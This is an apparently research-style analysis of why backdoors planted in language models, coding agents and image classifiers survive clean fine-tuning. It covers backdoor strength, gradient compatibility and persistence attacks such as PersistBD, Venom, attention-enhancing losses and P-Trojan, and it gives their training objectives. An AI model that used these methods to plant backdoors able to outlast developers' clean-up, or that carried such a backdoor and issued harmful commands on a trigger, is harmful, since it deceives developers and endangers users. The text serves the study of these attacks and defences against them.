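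The next table shows how fine-tuning affects two invented backdoors, with margins of 4 and 10, when it lowers each margin by 6.

| Backdoor | Margin | Probability of the target | Backdoor loss | Strength $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, before | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.0 |
| Weaker, after | −2 | 0.12 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Stronger, before | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10.0 |
| Stronger, after | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.0 |

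Both backdoors have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100% before fine-tuning, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. After fine-tuning, one is essentially gone and the other still works almost every time.

Compatibility also has a simple meaning here. In the two-way case, $g_b = -(1-p)\,\nabla m$, where $\nabla m$ is the gradient of the margin. The factor $1-p$ cancels when we divide by the length of $g_b$, and one clean step changes the margin by

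$$m' - m \approx \eta\, \|\nabla m\|\, C$$

This formula does not contain $p$, so clean training can reduce a strong backdoor's margin as quickly as a weak one's. The strong backdoor survives longer because it starts with a larger margin.

Real targets are more complicated. A harmful command is many tokens long, and both the margin and the amount that fine-tuning removes vary from input to input, so an ASR can end up at 20% instead of 0% or 100%. Inputs with small margins also dominate the average loss. If half the inputs have a margin of 10 and half a margin of 4, the average margin is 7 but $S$ is 4.7.

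*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes a real example of a thin margin, though it did not involve a backdoor. Correcting a language model's answer to a question about research methods made it wrongly answer an unrelated question about whether two sentences on losing weight were duplicates. Before the correction, the score for "duplicates" was only 0.07 higher than the score for "not". The correction lowered both scores, but it lowered "duplicates" by 0.14 more, which changed the answer. Much larger changes to the scores of the same two words made no difference on the research question, where neither word was a plausible answer. Jin and Ren's simple method for forecasting such errors, based on how score changes carry over between examples, worked on BART models but failed on T5 models.

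### What fine-tuning did to three coding agents

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, by training each on pairs of transcripts of programming tasks. In one transcript of each pair, some code contained the trigger and the agent's next action was a harmful command. The other transcript had no trigger, and the agent carried on as normal. They measured the ASR and the false triggering rate on 100 unfinished transcripts, with and without the trigger.

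They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 transcripts of successful work on other programming tasks, which the models learned to reproduce. The ASR fell from 100% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion model and 7% for the 30-billion model. It fluctuated during this stage, so a single measurement partway through could have been misleading.

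Roughly doubling the number of updates on the same transcripts lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. From 17%, training on 4,871 transcripts that the developer had not used before lowered it to 2%, while a shorter run on the old transcripts lowered it only to 16%.

The formula from Ren and colleagues suggests a reason. Once the model predicts its training transcripts well, $e_c$ is small, so the clean gradients are small and the backdoor hardly changes. In the 30-billion model, the training loss fell from about 0.22 to less than 0.03 during fine-tuning. New transcripts would make the gradients larger again. This would also fit the earlier finding that a wider variety of product reviews weakened triggers much more than repeated passes over the same reviews.

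But the new transcripts recorded failed attempts at the tasks, so they may have eroded the backdoor because they differed from the successful ones, not merely because they were new. The length of the run is a less likely explanation, since an equally long run on the old transcripts had removed only three percentage points. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model remained as useful after learning from failed attempts.

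### Why reinforcement learning changed so little

The developer's second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted programming tasks itself, and training made the actions in its more successful attempts more likely. Afterwards, the ASRs were 7%, 20% and 8%, almost the same as before. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* likewise found that reinforcement learning lowered the ASR only modestly, if at all.

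In a few cases the ASR rose. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger as early as possible in the transcript, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR went from 6% to 12%. A difference of six in 100 could easily be chance. In the same test in an earlier round of experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. They do not know what caused it.

The changes may be small because reinforcement learning disturbs a model's existing behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and to train a robot-control model to pick up a can. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved the older abilities much better.

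Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task, which they measure with KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate outputs from elsewhere, which may be very unlike its own. Reinforcement learning starts from outputs the model already produces and makes the good ones more likely. In a small image experiment, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They could also work out which correct labels would move that model's probabilities least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the outputs the model learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

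The relationship was weaker in their language models, where KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but its correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Both studies measured the loss of ordinary abilities, not the loss of backdoors.

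A simpler explanation for the coding agents may be that the reinforcement learning stage used a learning rate at most a hundredth as large as the supervised stage, and a twentieth as many updates. A supervised stage with such a small learning rate and so few updates might also have left the ASR unchanged. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a backdoor in a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words kept an ASR of at least 99% through 25 passes of clean fine-tuning at two low learning rates. At about three times the higher rate, the ASR ended anywhere from 0% to 69%, depending on how strongly training also shrank the weights.

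### Varying strength and compatibility

The backdoors in the three agents survived fine-tuning to different degrees, but comparing the agents doesn't show which properties make the difference. To find out, Zhan and colleagues trained two low-rank corrections to a single backdoored model. One lowered the backdoor loss, and the other raised compatibility while keeping the backdoor loss close to its original value. They added the corrections in different proportions to make a range of variants, then gave each variant the same clean fine-tuning at least twice.

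In the earlier comparison, where the ASR after fine-tuning rose with strength from 23% to as much as 95%, the variants had compatibility close to zero, between −0.009 and 0.008. Zhan and colleagues also compared variants of similar strength in two groups, one with $S$ between 12.8 and 13.0 and the other between 14.5 and 14.8. In both groups, the ASR after fine-tuning generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Random low-rank corrections barely changed compatibility, so an attacker probably has to train deliberately to raise it.

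The one-step formula does not fully explain the large effect of strength. When compatibility is close to zero, the formula predicts that the first clean step will hardly change the backdoor loss, yet the weakest variants ended with an ASR of only 23%. Most of the damage must have come from later steps, after the gradients had changed, or from effects that the linear approximation leaves out. A large margin may also protect a backdoor against this damage.

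The sweeps also do not isolate the two factors. Each correction changes many parameters at once, so variants with different strengths may also differ in other ways that affect survival.

A further problem is that the sweeps used an earlier division of the transcripts, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. For example, 470 of the attacker's clean transcripts were also in the developer's training set. With this division, the original backdoor had an ASR of 40% after supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion model and 49% on the 3-billion model. When Zhan and colleagues separated the data by task, these figures fell to 20% and 8%. They did not repeat the sweeps with the separated data, so the percentages in the sweeps are probably too high for an attacker who has none of the developer's data, although the trend with strength may well hold.

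### Raising both factors before release

Zhan and colleagues next combined the two aims in an attack called PersistBD, which trains an already backdoored model a little further before the attacker releases it. The training objective has three parts:

- Make the target more likely on triggered inputs, which raises strength.
- Keep the clean loss low after a small hypothetical step that strengthens the backdoor, which encourages compatibility.
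- Keep the clean loss low at the model's actual parameters, so that it still behaves normally on clean inputs.

The hypothetical step encourages compatibility because moving in a direction that strengthens the backdoor can lower the clean loss only if the two gradients partly align. The attacker uses other clean transcripts from the same field in place of the developer's data.

The following results come from the data separated by task. Each cell gives the value for the original backdoor, then the refined one.

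| Model size (parameters) | Strength $S$ | Compatibility $C$ | ASR after supervised fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% | 7% → 22% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% | 20% → 76% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% | 8% → 36% |

The refinement raised both factors at every model size, and the backdoor survived fine-tuning better. The gain on the 3-billion-parameter model was much smaller than in the earlier experiments with overlapping data, where the refined backdoor kept an attack success rate of 74% after supervised fine-tuning.

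Strength and compatibility do not predict which size of model will keep its backdoor best. The refined 30-billion model scored highest on both, but its ASR after fine-tuning was half that of the 7-billion model. One possible reason is that the margin's sensitivity to parameter changes, $\|\nabla m\|$, can differ between models. The margin formula multiplies compatibility, $C$, by this sensitivity, so the same compatibility can have a larger effect in one model than in another.

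The refinement did not noticeably reduce the models' ability to do normal work after the developer's training. The original and refined versions of the 7-billion-parameter model each solved 27 of 300 benchmark tasks after reinforcement learning. Planting the original backdoor did much more harm in the 30-billion-parameter model, which solved 101 of the tasks beforehand and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared that model with the clean version would probably notice that something was wrong.

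### A strong backdoor also has to be selective

Backdoor strength $S$ can be high even when the trigger hardly matters. If the target's log-odds are 10 with the trigger and −10 without it, the log-odds dependency $D(x)$ is 20. If the log-odds without the trigger are 8 instead, the dependency is only 2, but $S$ is about 10 in both cases.

The two variants described earlier, which gave the target on most clean inputs, were versions of PersistBD on the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues made each one by removing one part of the objective. The table gives strength, compatibility and the false triggering rate at release, and the ASR after supervised fine-tuning.

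| Training objective | Strength $S$ | Compatibility $C$ | False triggering rate | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 14.3 | +0.016 | 5% | 74% |
| No strength part | 5.5 | +0.006 | 0% | 5% |
| No compatibility part | 9.3 | −0.058 | 99% | 0% |
| No clean-behaviour part | 11.7 | −0.508 | 87% | 0% |

Without the strength part, the model still responded only to the trigger, but its attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was just 5%. Responding only to the trigger is therefore not enough to make a backdoor last.

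Strength cannot explain why the two unselective backdoors vanished, because both were much stronger than the selective one that kept 5%. Negative compatibility better explains the loss of the variant with a $C$ of −0.508. It explains the loss of the variant with a $C$ of −0.058 less well, because the original backdoor partly survived with a slightly lower $C$ of −0.079. The most obvious difference between this variant and the original is the variant's false triggering, which clean fine-tuning corrects directly.

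Such corrections are unusually strong. Ren and colleagues measure the size of the error on a training token by the squared length of $e_c$, which ranges from 0 to 2. It approaches 2 when the model is almost certain of a wrong token and gives the right one almost no chance, as when a model confidently starts a harmful command on a clean input. They found that a few errors close to this maximum can abruptly destroy a model's existing behaviour, and call this a collision.

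False triggering and negative compatibility are probably related causes. If the model gives the target with and without the trigger, it is likely to use many of the same parameters in both cases. Training that makes the target less likely on clean inputs will then also make it less likely on triggered inputs, so the clean gradient opposes the backdoor. Dependence on the trigger protects the backdoor because there is no false triggering to correct. A large margin protects it separately, and a backdoor seems to need both to survive fine-tuning.

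### What the first step cannot predict

Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the gradients at the start may not describe what happens later. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity between examples, $K$, stayed fairly stable throughout training in an experiment with handwritten digits, which is somewhat reassuring. But the errors $e_b$ and $e_c$ change as the model learns. Ren and colleagues also describe erosion, a slow form of forgetting in which many small conflicts add up although no single update does much damage.

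Even if the margin falls at a constant rate, the loss rises slowly at first and then faster. For the invented backdoor with a margin of 10, extending the initial slope of the loss curve predicts a backdoor loss of about 0.0003 after the margin has fallen by 6. The actual loss is 0.018, nearly 60 times as high. A strong backdoor can therefore lose much of its margin before its loss rises noticeably.

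A similar pattern appears in image models. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) used clean images to fine-tune models backdoored by four different attacks. They then measured the backdoor loss along the straight line in parameter space from each backdoored model to its fine-tuned version, and for up to the same distance beyond it. The loss was still low at the fine-tuned model for every attack except *BadNets*. Further along the line, the backdoor loss rose sharply across the attacks and the ASR fell, while performance on clean images suffered little.

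The invented backdoor would behave similarly. Its margin starts at 10, falls to 4 after fine-tuning, and would reach −2 after moving the same distance again if it kept falling at the same rate. The target's probability would barely change over the first half of the line, from 0.99995 to 0.98, but would fall to 0.12 over the second. On this reading, ordinary fine-tuning was already eroding those image backdoors but stopped too soon to remove them.

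Wei and colleagues give a different explanation. They assume that the attacker has trained the model to a minimum of the backdoor loss, where $g_b$ is zero and the first-order term disappears. The next term in the approximation then decides what happens:

$$L_b(\theta + d) - L_b(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the backdoor loss curves around the minimum. The loss cannot curve downwards in any direction there, so moving away tends to raise it, roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. Compatibility is undefined at an exact minimum, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. But training usually stops near a minimum, where the gradient is very small but still has a direction.

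Both terms can matter in the same step. If $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature, the backdoor loss after one clean step satisfies

$$L_b(\theta') \le L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2 \|g_c\|^2$$

*BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that match images with text, uses such a bound and concludes that clean fine-tuning does not lower the ASR if the gradients agree and the learning rate is small enough. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term, so a large step may harm a backdoor even when the gradients agree. This could be why the backdoor in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* survived at low learning rates but not at a higher one. But the bound covers only one step, and both the gradients and the curvature can change before the next.

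A model with an ASR of zero may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) removed a backdoor's harmful action by training the agent on a second, known trigger and then training it to ignore that one. The agent behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but its middle layers still contained traces of recognising it.

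## How do attackers try to make the dependency stronger?

Ordinary poisoning trains a model to lower the clean loss and the backdoor loss together. These losses specify what the model should output but not how to compute it, so an attacker who controls training can add another training objective. Some attacks direct the model's attention to the trigger. Others make the model process triggered inputs much as it processes ordinary inputs from the target class. Still others search for a backdoor that clean training will reinforce.

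### Directing attention to the trigger

BERT and other transformer models use components called attention heads to pass information between tokens. For each token $i$, a head assigns a weight $A_{i,j}$ to every token $j$ in the text. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output for token $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where the vector $v_j$ carries information about token $j$. If a head puts all its weight on the trigger, its output is the trigger's vector, whatever the rest of the text says.

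Backdoored models attend more to the trigger even without special training. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) examined a BERT sentiment classifier with an ordinary backdoor. On triggered inputs, the trigger received an average attention weight of 0.125, compared with 0.037 for the other tokens. In a clean model, the same trigger received 0.042, about as much as any other word. A few heads accounted for most of the difference. Among the 1% of heads that attended to the trigger most, the average weight was 0.89 in the backdoored model and 0.21 in the clean one.

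Lyu and colleagues turned this observation into a training objective. They pick $H$ heads at random and add the following loss for each poisoned input of $n$ tokens, with the trigger at position $k$:

$$L_{\mathrm{att}} = -\frac{1}{nH} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{i,k}$$

The loss is 0 if no token in the chosen heads attends to the trigger and −1 if every token puts all its attention on the trigger. The loss does not apply to clean inputs, so attention on those inputs stays normal.

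This formula does not include the target, so a model could satisfy it by attending to the trigger in every chosen head and then not using those heads' output. The backdoor loss is still needed to link the trigger to the target, but that link is easier to learn when several heads already pass on little besides the trigger.

The extra attention loss should help most when the poisoned examples have correct labels, because the model then has little other reason to use the trigger. The loss pushes the model towards the trigger however well it already predicts the label, without changing the text to make the ordinary features harder to use.

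The results fit this reasoning. With 1% of the sentiment data poisoned and wrong labels on the poisoned examples, a rare-word trigger already had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9% on BERT, so the attention loss could add almost nothing. With correct labels, the attention loss raised the ASR from 22% to 100% for the rare-word trigger and from 58% to 100% for a whole-sentence trigger. Clean accuracy stayed at about 91%. When the trigger was a writing style, the ASR rose only from 38% to 49%, perhaps because a style has no particular tokens to attend to.

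### Did the extra attention help against defences?

ONION, one of two input defences that Lyu and colleagues tested, deletes words that make a text less fluent. Against the rare-word trigger with correct labels, it cut the ASR of the model trained with the attention loss from 100% to 16%, slightly below the 22% for the model trained without that loss. A stronger dependency on the trigger does not help the attacker once the defender has deleted the trigger. ONION did not detect the sentence trigger, and the ASR with that trigger stayed at 98%.

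The other defence, RAP, looks for inputs whose classification is unusually hard to disturb. Under RAP, the rare-word attack had an ASR of 100% with the attention loss and 23% without it, but the gap was just as large without RAP. An attack called NeuBA gives a fairer comparison because its ASR started at 99.9% both with and without the attention loss when the poisoned examples had wrong labels. RAP reduced it to 56% with the attention loss and 29% without. For another attack, LWP, RAP lowered the ASR from 95% to 74% with the attention loss and left it at 60% without. The attention loss therefore raised the ASR much more reliably than it protected the backdoor from defences.

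Two other defences test whether a model contains a backdoor. Their accuracy on models trained with the attention loss ranged from 42% to 67%, not much better than guessing, but the figures include no comparison with the same attacks without that loss.

None of these four defences retrains the model, so the experiments don't show whether extra attention helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning. It could help by increasing the target's margin, but attention weights are a poor substitute for measuring that margin, because later layers may make more or less use of the heads' output.

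### A model that needs the trigger to work at all

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes an image classifier depend entirely on a trigger to protect it from theft. The company that owns the classifier derives the trigger from the physical quirks of its own hardware and trains the classifier to work only on images that carry it. A thief who copies the weights but not the hardware should get a useless model.

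The training set has images with the trigger and their correct labels, and images without the trigger and random wrong labels. The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{triggered, correct}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{untriggered, wrong}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily to punish useful answers on untriggered images. There is no single target label. The trigger decides whether the model gives the right answer, whatever that answer is.

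On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained this way classified 94.1% of images correctly with the trigger and 6.0% without it. An ordinary network got 94.2%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the locked network did worse than chance on untriggered images. It must therefore still recognise the right class to some extent to avoid choosing it. In a plot of the network's internal features, untriggered images of the same class still formed faint clusters, which supports this. On harder datasets, the locked network also kept some accuracy without the trigger. With a hundred classes, it classified 13.7% of untriggered images correctly, well above the 1% expected from guessing.

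This dependency should be easy to train away. Unlike with an ordinary backdoor, every correctly labelled clean image trains the network to change what it does without the trigger, and the network still partly retains the features it needs for the right answer.

Yang and colleagues therefore added another stage of training, which pushes the loss on correctly labelled clean images up instead of down. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 clean images for ten passes. Accuracy without the trigger stayed below 1%, and accuracy with it went from 89.33% to 89.31%. (They describe a rise of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy without the trigger, but their figures fall from 0.55% to 0.15%.)

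A thief could well have more than 100 images, so this is a mild test. It also can't show that strong dependency resists fine-tuning, because the model had been separately trained to resist it.

Yang and colleagues found an easier way around the lock by searching for a small pattern that would restore accuracy on clean images without changing the weights. The search recovered more than 90% on CIFAR-10. When they trained the network on very noisy images instead, the search recovered only 14%, but the owner's accuracy dropped to 78%.

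### Sharing the target class's decision path

Many defences against backdoors in image models rely on the fact that triggered images activate different internal units from clean ones. A defender can prune units that clean images barely activate, or fine-tune the model until its unusual responses fade. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to remove this difference in activation. Their method, Venom, is added to an existing attack and requires the attacker to control the training process.

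The attacker first trains a clean model and looks for the target class's decision path, the units that matter most for recognising that class. Zhao and colleagues choose ten units in the last convolutional layer. These units must respond consistently, but not identically, to images of the target class. They also favour units that matter for several other classes.

Venom then trains the backdoored model with the usual losses and an imitation loss. Let $a_n(x)$ be the response of unit $n$ in the backdoored model to a training image $x$ labelled as the target, with or without the trigger. Let $r_n(x_{\text{ref}})$ be the response of the same unit in the clean model to a random clean image of the target class. The imitation loss is

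$$L_{\mathrm{im}} = \sum_n \left\| \frac{a_n(x)}{\|a_n(x)\|_2} - \frac{r_n(x_{\text{ref}})}{\|r_n(x_{\text{ref}})\|_2} \right\|_1$$

Each unit's response is a small grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. The formula scales both grids to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between them, so it compares the pattern of the response, not its overall strength. If the target is "dog", an image of a horse with a red square has to produce a pattern in these units similar to the one a real dog image produces.

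Removing the backdoor should then reduce accuracy. If a defender prunes a unit that carries the backdoor, the model also loses part of its ability to recognise dogs. If the defender fine-tunes on clean data, training on the pictures of dogs preserves the units that the backdoor needs.

In the similarity matrix $K$ from the previous section, sharing units increases the entry for a triggered image and a clean dog. Both have the label "dog", so learning one tends to strengthen the other. But a triggered horse still looks like a horse, and if it shares units with clean horses, training on them weakens the backdoor by making the model less likely to output "dog" for the triggered horse. Venom pulls triggered images towards the target class, which should favour sharing units with clean images of that class.

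### How much did Venom help?

Zhao and colleagues added Venom to eight attacks and tested each against eight defences, on four combinations of network and dataset. Before any defence was applied, Venom made little difference, raising the average ASR from 88.7% to 91.2% and lowering clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

After the defences, average survivability rose from 39.10% to 62.45%. This score is not an ASR. Let $a$ be the ASR after the defence, $B$ the clean accuracy before it and $d$ the accuracy lost, all as fractions. The score is

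$$0.95\,a + 0.05\,\frac{0.1 - d}{1.1 - B} \quad \text{if } d \le 0.1$$

$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,\frac{d - 0.1}{B - 0.1} \quad \text{if } d > 0.1$$

So if the defence lowers accuracy by more than ten points, any further loss raises the attack's survivability score. Zhao and colleagues reason that a defender would throw away the ruined model and go back to the backdoored one. In one test without Venom, a defence reduced a traffic-sign model's ASR to zero but also its accuracy to 5%, so the attack still scored 47% for survivability.

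Such cases hardly affect the overall result. The average plain ASR over the same tests rises from 39.1% to 63.4%, almost the same as the rise in survivability.

One of the eight defences was ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. The table gives the average ASR of the eight attacks before and after this fine-tuning.

| Network and dataset | Original attack, before | Original attack, after | With Venom, before | With Venom, after |
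|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 93.89% | 31.77% | 94.38% | 77.21% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 80.01% | 20.45% | 87.05% | 66.45% |
| VGG19, German traffic signs | 87.90% | 42.93% | 89.26% | 77.21% |
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.11% | 47.09% | 94.02% | 66.01% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On VGG19 with CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut TrojanNN's success rate to 8% without Venom but left it at 97% with Venom. On PreActResNet18, fine-tuning cut it to 4% without Venom and 3% with it.

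Zhao and colleagues examined a clean-label attack in which the model had learned to treat the trigger as the target class. At release, it classified only about 1% of clean target-class images correctly. Without Venom, fine-tuning restored that accuracy to 88% and reduced the ASR from 99% to 27%. With Venom, the accuracy also recovered, but the ASR was still 86%. The idea of a shared path would predict that the backdoor survives while the model relearns the class.

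### Does removal really cost accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, a pruning defence called CLP reduced the attack success rate of one Venom-enhanced attack to 3%, but clean accuracy fell from 90% to 73%. Against the same attack without Venom, CLP left a success rate of 34% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

In other tests, removing the backdoor barely reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning cut TrojanNN's ASR to 3% on PreActResNet18 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. On traffic signs, a defence called I-BAU, which trains the model against simulated triggers, reduced the ASR of Venom-enhanced BadNets to zero and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

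A backdoor can't share its whole path with the target class. The model has to treat a horse differently when a red square is present, so something in the network must respond to the square. In Venom, the backdoor and the target class share ten units in one late layer. A defence that disrupts trigger detection earlier in the network can leave those units intact, so the model will still recognise dogs.

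The choice of units explains only part of the benefit. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the ten selected units with random ones from the same layer, average survivability on VGG19 with CIFAR-10 fell from 69.7% to 58.8%. The original attacks scored 41.1%, so random units still gave about three-fifths of the improvement. Imitating the target class anywhere in that layer may be enough to help, or part of the benefit may come from Venom's other changes to training, such as starting from a partly trained clean model.

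Venom does not clearly increase decision dependency. The model still classified images normally without the trigger and gave the target class with it, so its decision depended on the trigger about as much as before. Venom did change how the network carried out the decision. Heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to the decision shifted from the trigger to the object itself.

### Penalising gradients that conflict

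An attacker can also work directly on how clean training affects the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues did this in 2020 for language models that a user would download and fine-tune. The attacker wants a low backdoor loss after the user's training, which means solving

$$\min_\theta\; L_b(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

where $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ stands for the parameters the user ends up with. Solving this exactly is hard, because every change to the starting parameters would require fine-tuning the model again to see the effect. Kurita and colleagues look only at the first step instead, and minimise

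$$L_b(\theta) + \lambda \max(0,\, -g_b \cdot g_c)$$

The second part is zero if the backdoor and clean gradients agree or are unrelated. If they conflict, it grows with the size of the conflict. This penalizes backdoors that clean training would immediately start to erase, but gives no extra reward for backdoors that clean training would strengthen.

The attacker does not know the user's data, so they have to estimate $g_c$ from a similar dataset. In one set of tests, the attacker used reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon, and the user then fine-tuned a BERT model on a different collection of film reviews. A clean model reached 92.9% accuracy.

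| Attacker's data | ASR, plain poisoning | ASR with the penalty | Clean accuracy, plain poisoning | Clean accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 92.2% |

ASR rises sharply only with IMDb, even though it also contains film reviews and should be the closest match to the user's data. Plain poisoning on IMDb also damaged clean accuracy by far the most, so something besides the difference in subject matter must have gone wrong. The gain in clean accuracy is smaller but appears in all three rows.

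Before training with the penalty, Kurita and colleagues also replaced the model's internal representation of a rare trigger word with an average of those for words that already indicated the target class. Because the trigger word is rare, the user's fine-tuning should barely change its representation. This version had an ASR of 100% in all three tests, but the penalty alone had already brought the ASR close to that.

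### P-Trojan chooses the trigger instead

Cui and colleagues apply the gradient idea to the trigger itself. Their attack, P-Trojan, starts with a pretrained model and searches for trigger tokens that maximise the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_b, g_c) = \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

This is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To keep the calculation manageable, P-Trojan uses gradients with respect to the model's final-layer token representations instead of its parameters. The attacker then plants the backdoor by ordinary poisoned training with the chosen trigger.

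On a model with half a billion parameters, a plain rare-token trigger had a cosine of 0.20 and P-Trojan's trigger had a cosine of 0.60. Both backdoors had an ASR of 100% at release. Clean-up training on correctly labelled examples of the same sentiment task reduced the plain backdoor's ASR to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%.

The effect is in the expected direction, but the plain trigger's result is puzzling. Its cosine was positive, so the first-order formula predicts that clean training would strengthen that backdoor too. The cosine may have changed during poisoning or clean-up. Alignment in the final-layer representations may also be a poor measure of alignment in the parameters, which are what training changes.

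Optimising the trigger in any way might make a backdoor stronger. To check this, Cui and colleagues included a baseline whose trigger they optimised to lower the backdoor loss, without regard to alignment. After clean-up, they trained all the models further on programming and mathematics, with some of the original sentiment data mixed in.

| Model size | Trigger chosen for | ASR at release | ASR after clean-up | ASR after further tasks |
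|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.5 billion | Gradient alignment | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 billion | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| 1 billion | Gradient alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 billion | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| 1.5 billion | Gradient alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drop from 100% to 4% on the largest model doesn't quite show that alignment matters more than strength. The baseline's trigger had a low loss before poisoned training, but what matters is the backdoor's strength after that training. P-Trojan's backdoors could have had larger margins at release as well as better alignment.

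### What the theorem can guarantee

Cui and colleagues support P-Trojan with a theorem that limits the gap between the backdoor loss and the clean loss:

$$|L_b - L_c| \le \beta\,\eta \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(g_b, g_c)}$$

Here $\beta$ limits how quickly the losses can change, and $\eta$ is an unspecified positive constant, not the learning rate. When the cosine is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the two losses would have to be equal.

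This can't be true in general, because two losses can differ even when their gradients point in the same direction. Suppose a sentiment model has two possible answers, the target is "positive", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a clean positive review and 0.5 on a triggered negative one. Raising the probability of "positive" would reduce both losses, so their gradients with respect to the final representation point in the same direction. The cosine between the gradients is 1, but the losses are 0.11 and 0.69.

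A corollary deals with fine-tuning. If the clean loss does not rise, and the parameters move by a total distance $\Delta$, it states that

$$L_b(\theta + \delta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos(g_b, g_c)$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the parameters, $G$ limits the length of the gradients and $\upsilon$ is another positive constant. (Cui and colleagues define $\Delta$ as an upper limit on the distance, but the last term makes sense only if the parameters actually move that far.) The bound has the same shape as the one-step bound in the previous section, with a benefit from alignment and a curvature cost.

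Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfect alignment, fine-tuning can't raise the backdoor loss. Their formula supports this only when the benefit is at least as large as the curvature cost:

$$\Delta \le \frac{2\,\upsilon\,G \cos(g_b, g_c)}{\beta}$$

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\upsilon G = 0.1$. The guarantee then covers updates up to a distance of 0.04 for a cosine of 0.2, 0.12 for a cosine of 0.6 and 0.2 for a cosine of 1. If the parameters move by 0.5, the formula allows the backdoor loss to rise by up to 0.075 even with perfect alignment. The backdoor may still survive a larger update, but the corollary doesn't guarantee it. Since nobody has measured the constants for these models, we can't use the formula to check whether the updates in the experiments were small enough.

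### Survival depended on what the user trained on

The condition that the clean loss must not rise also matters in practice. Cui and colleagues included sentiment data in the further training on programming and mathematics because users often replay old examples to stop a model forgetting an earlier task. With this data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the sentiment task was 88%, and P-Trojan's ASR stayed at 100%. When they left it out, accuracy fell to 81% and the ASR fell to 67%.

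A user who tries to preserve the sentiment task may therefore preserve the backdoor too. Both also survived when Cui and colleagues froze part of the model during the later training. The ASR stayed at 100% and sentiment accuracy at 95%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% under full training.

Cui and colleagues describe clean-up on the poisoned task as the worst case for the attacker. This may be true for most backdoors, because the clean data covers exactly the inputs the attacker wants to control. But P-Trojan selects its trigger by comparing the backdoor with that same task, so clean-up follows the gradient to which the attacker has already fitted the backdoor. The test without replayed data is harder for the attacker in this respect, and an ASR of 67% is still high enough to be dangerous.

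Zhan and colleagues later adapted P-Trojan to a 7-billion-parameter coding agent. After the developer's supervised fine-tuning, P-Trojan's ASR was 52%, compared with 40% for a plain backdoor. They tested each on only 100 inputs, so the 12-point difference could partly be chance. They also used the earlier, partly overlapping data and did not repeat the tests with separate data.

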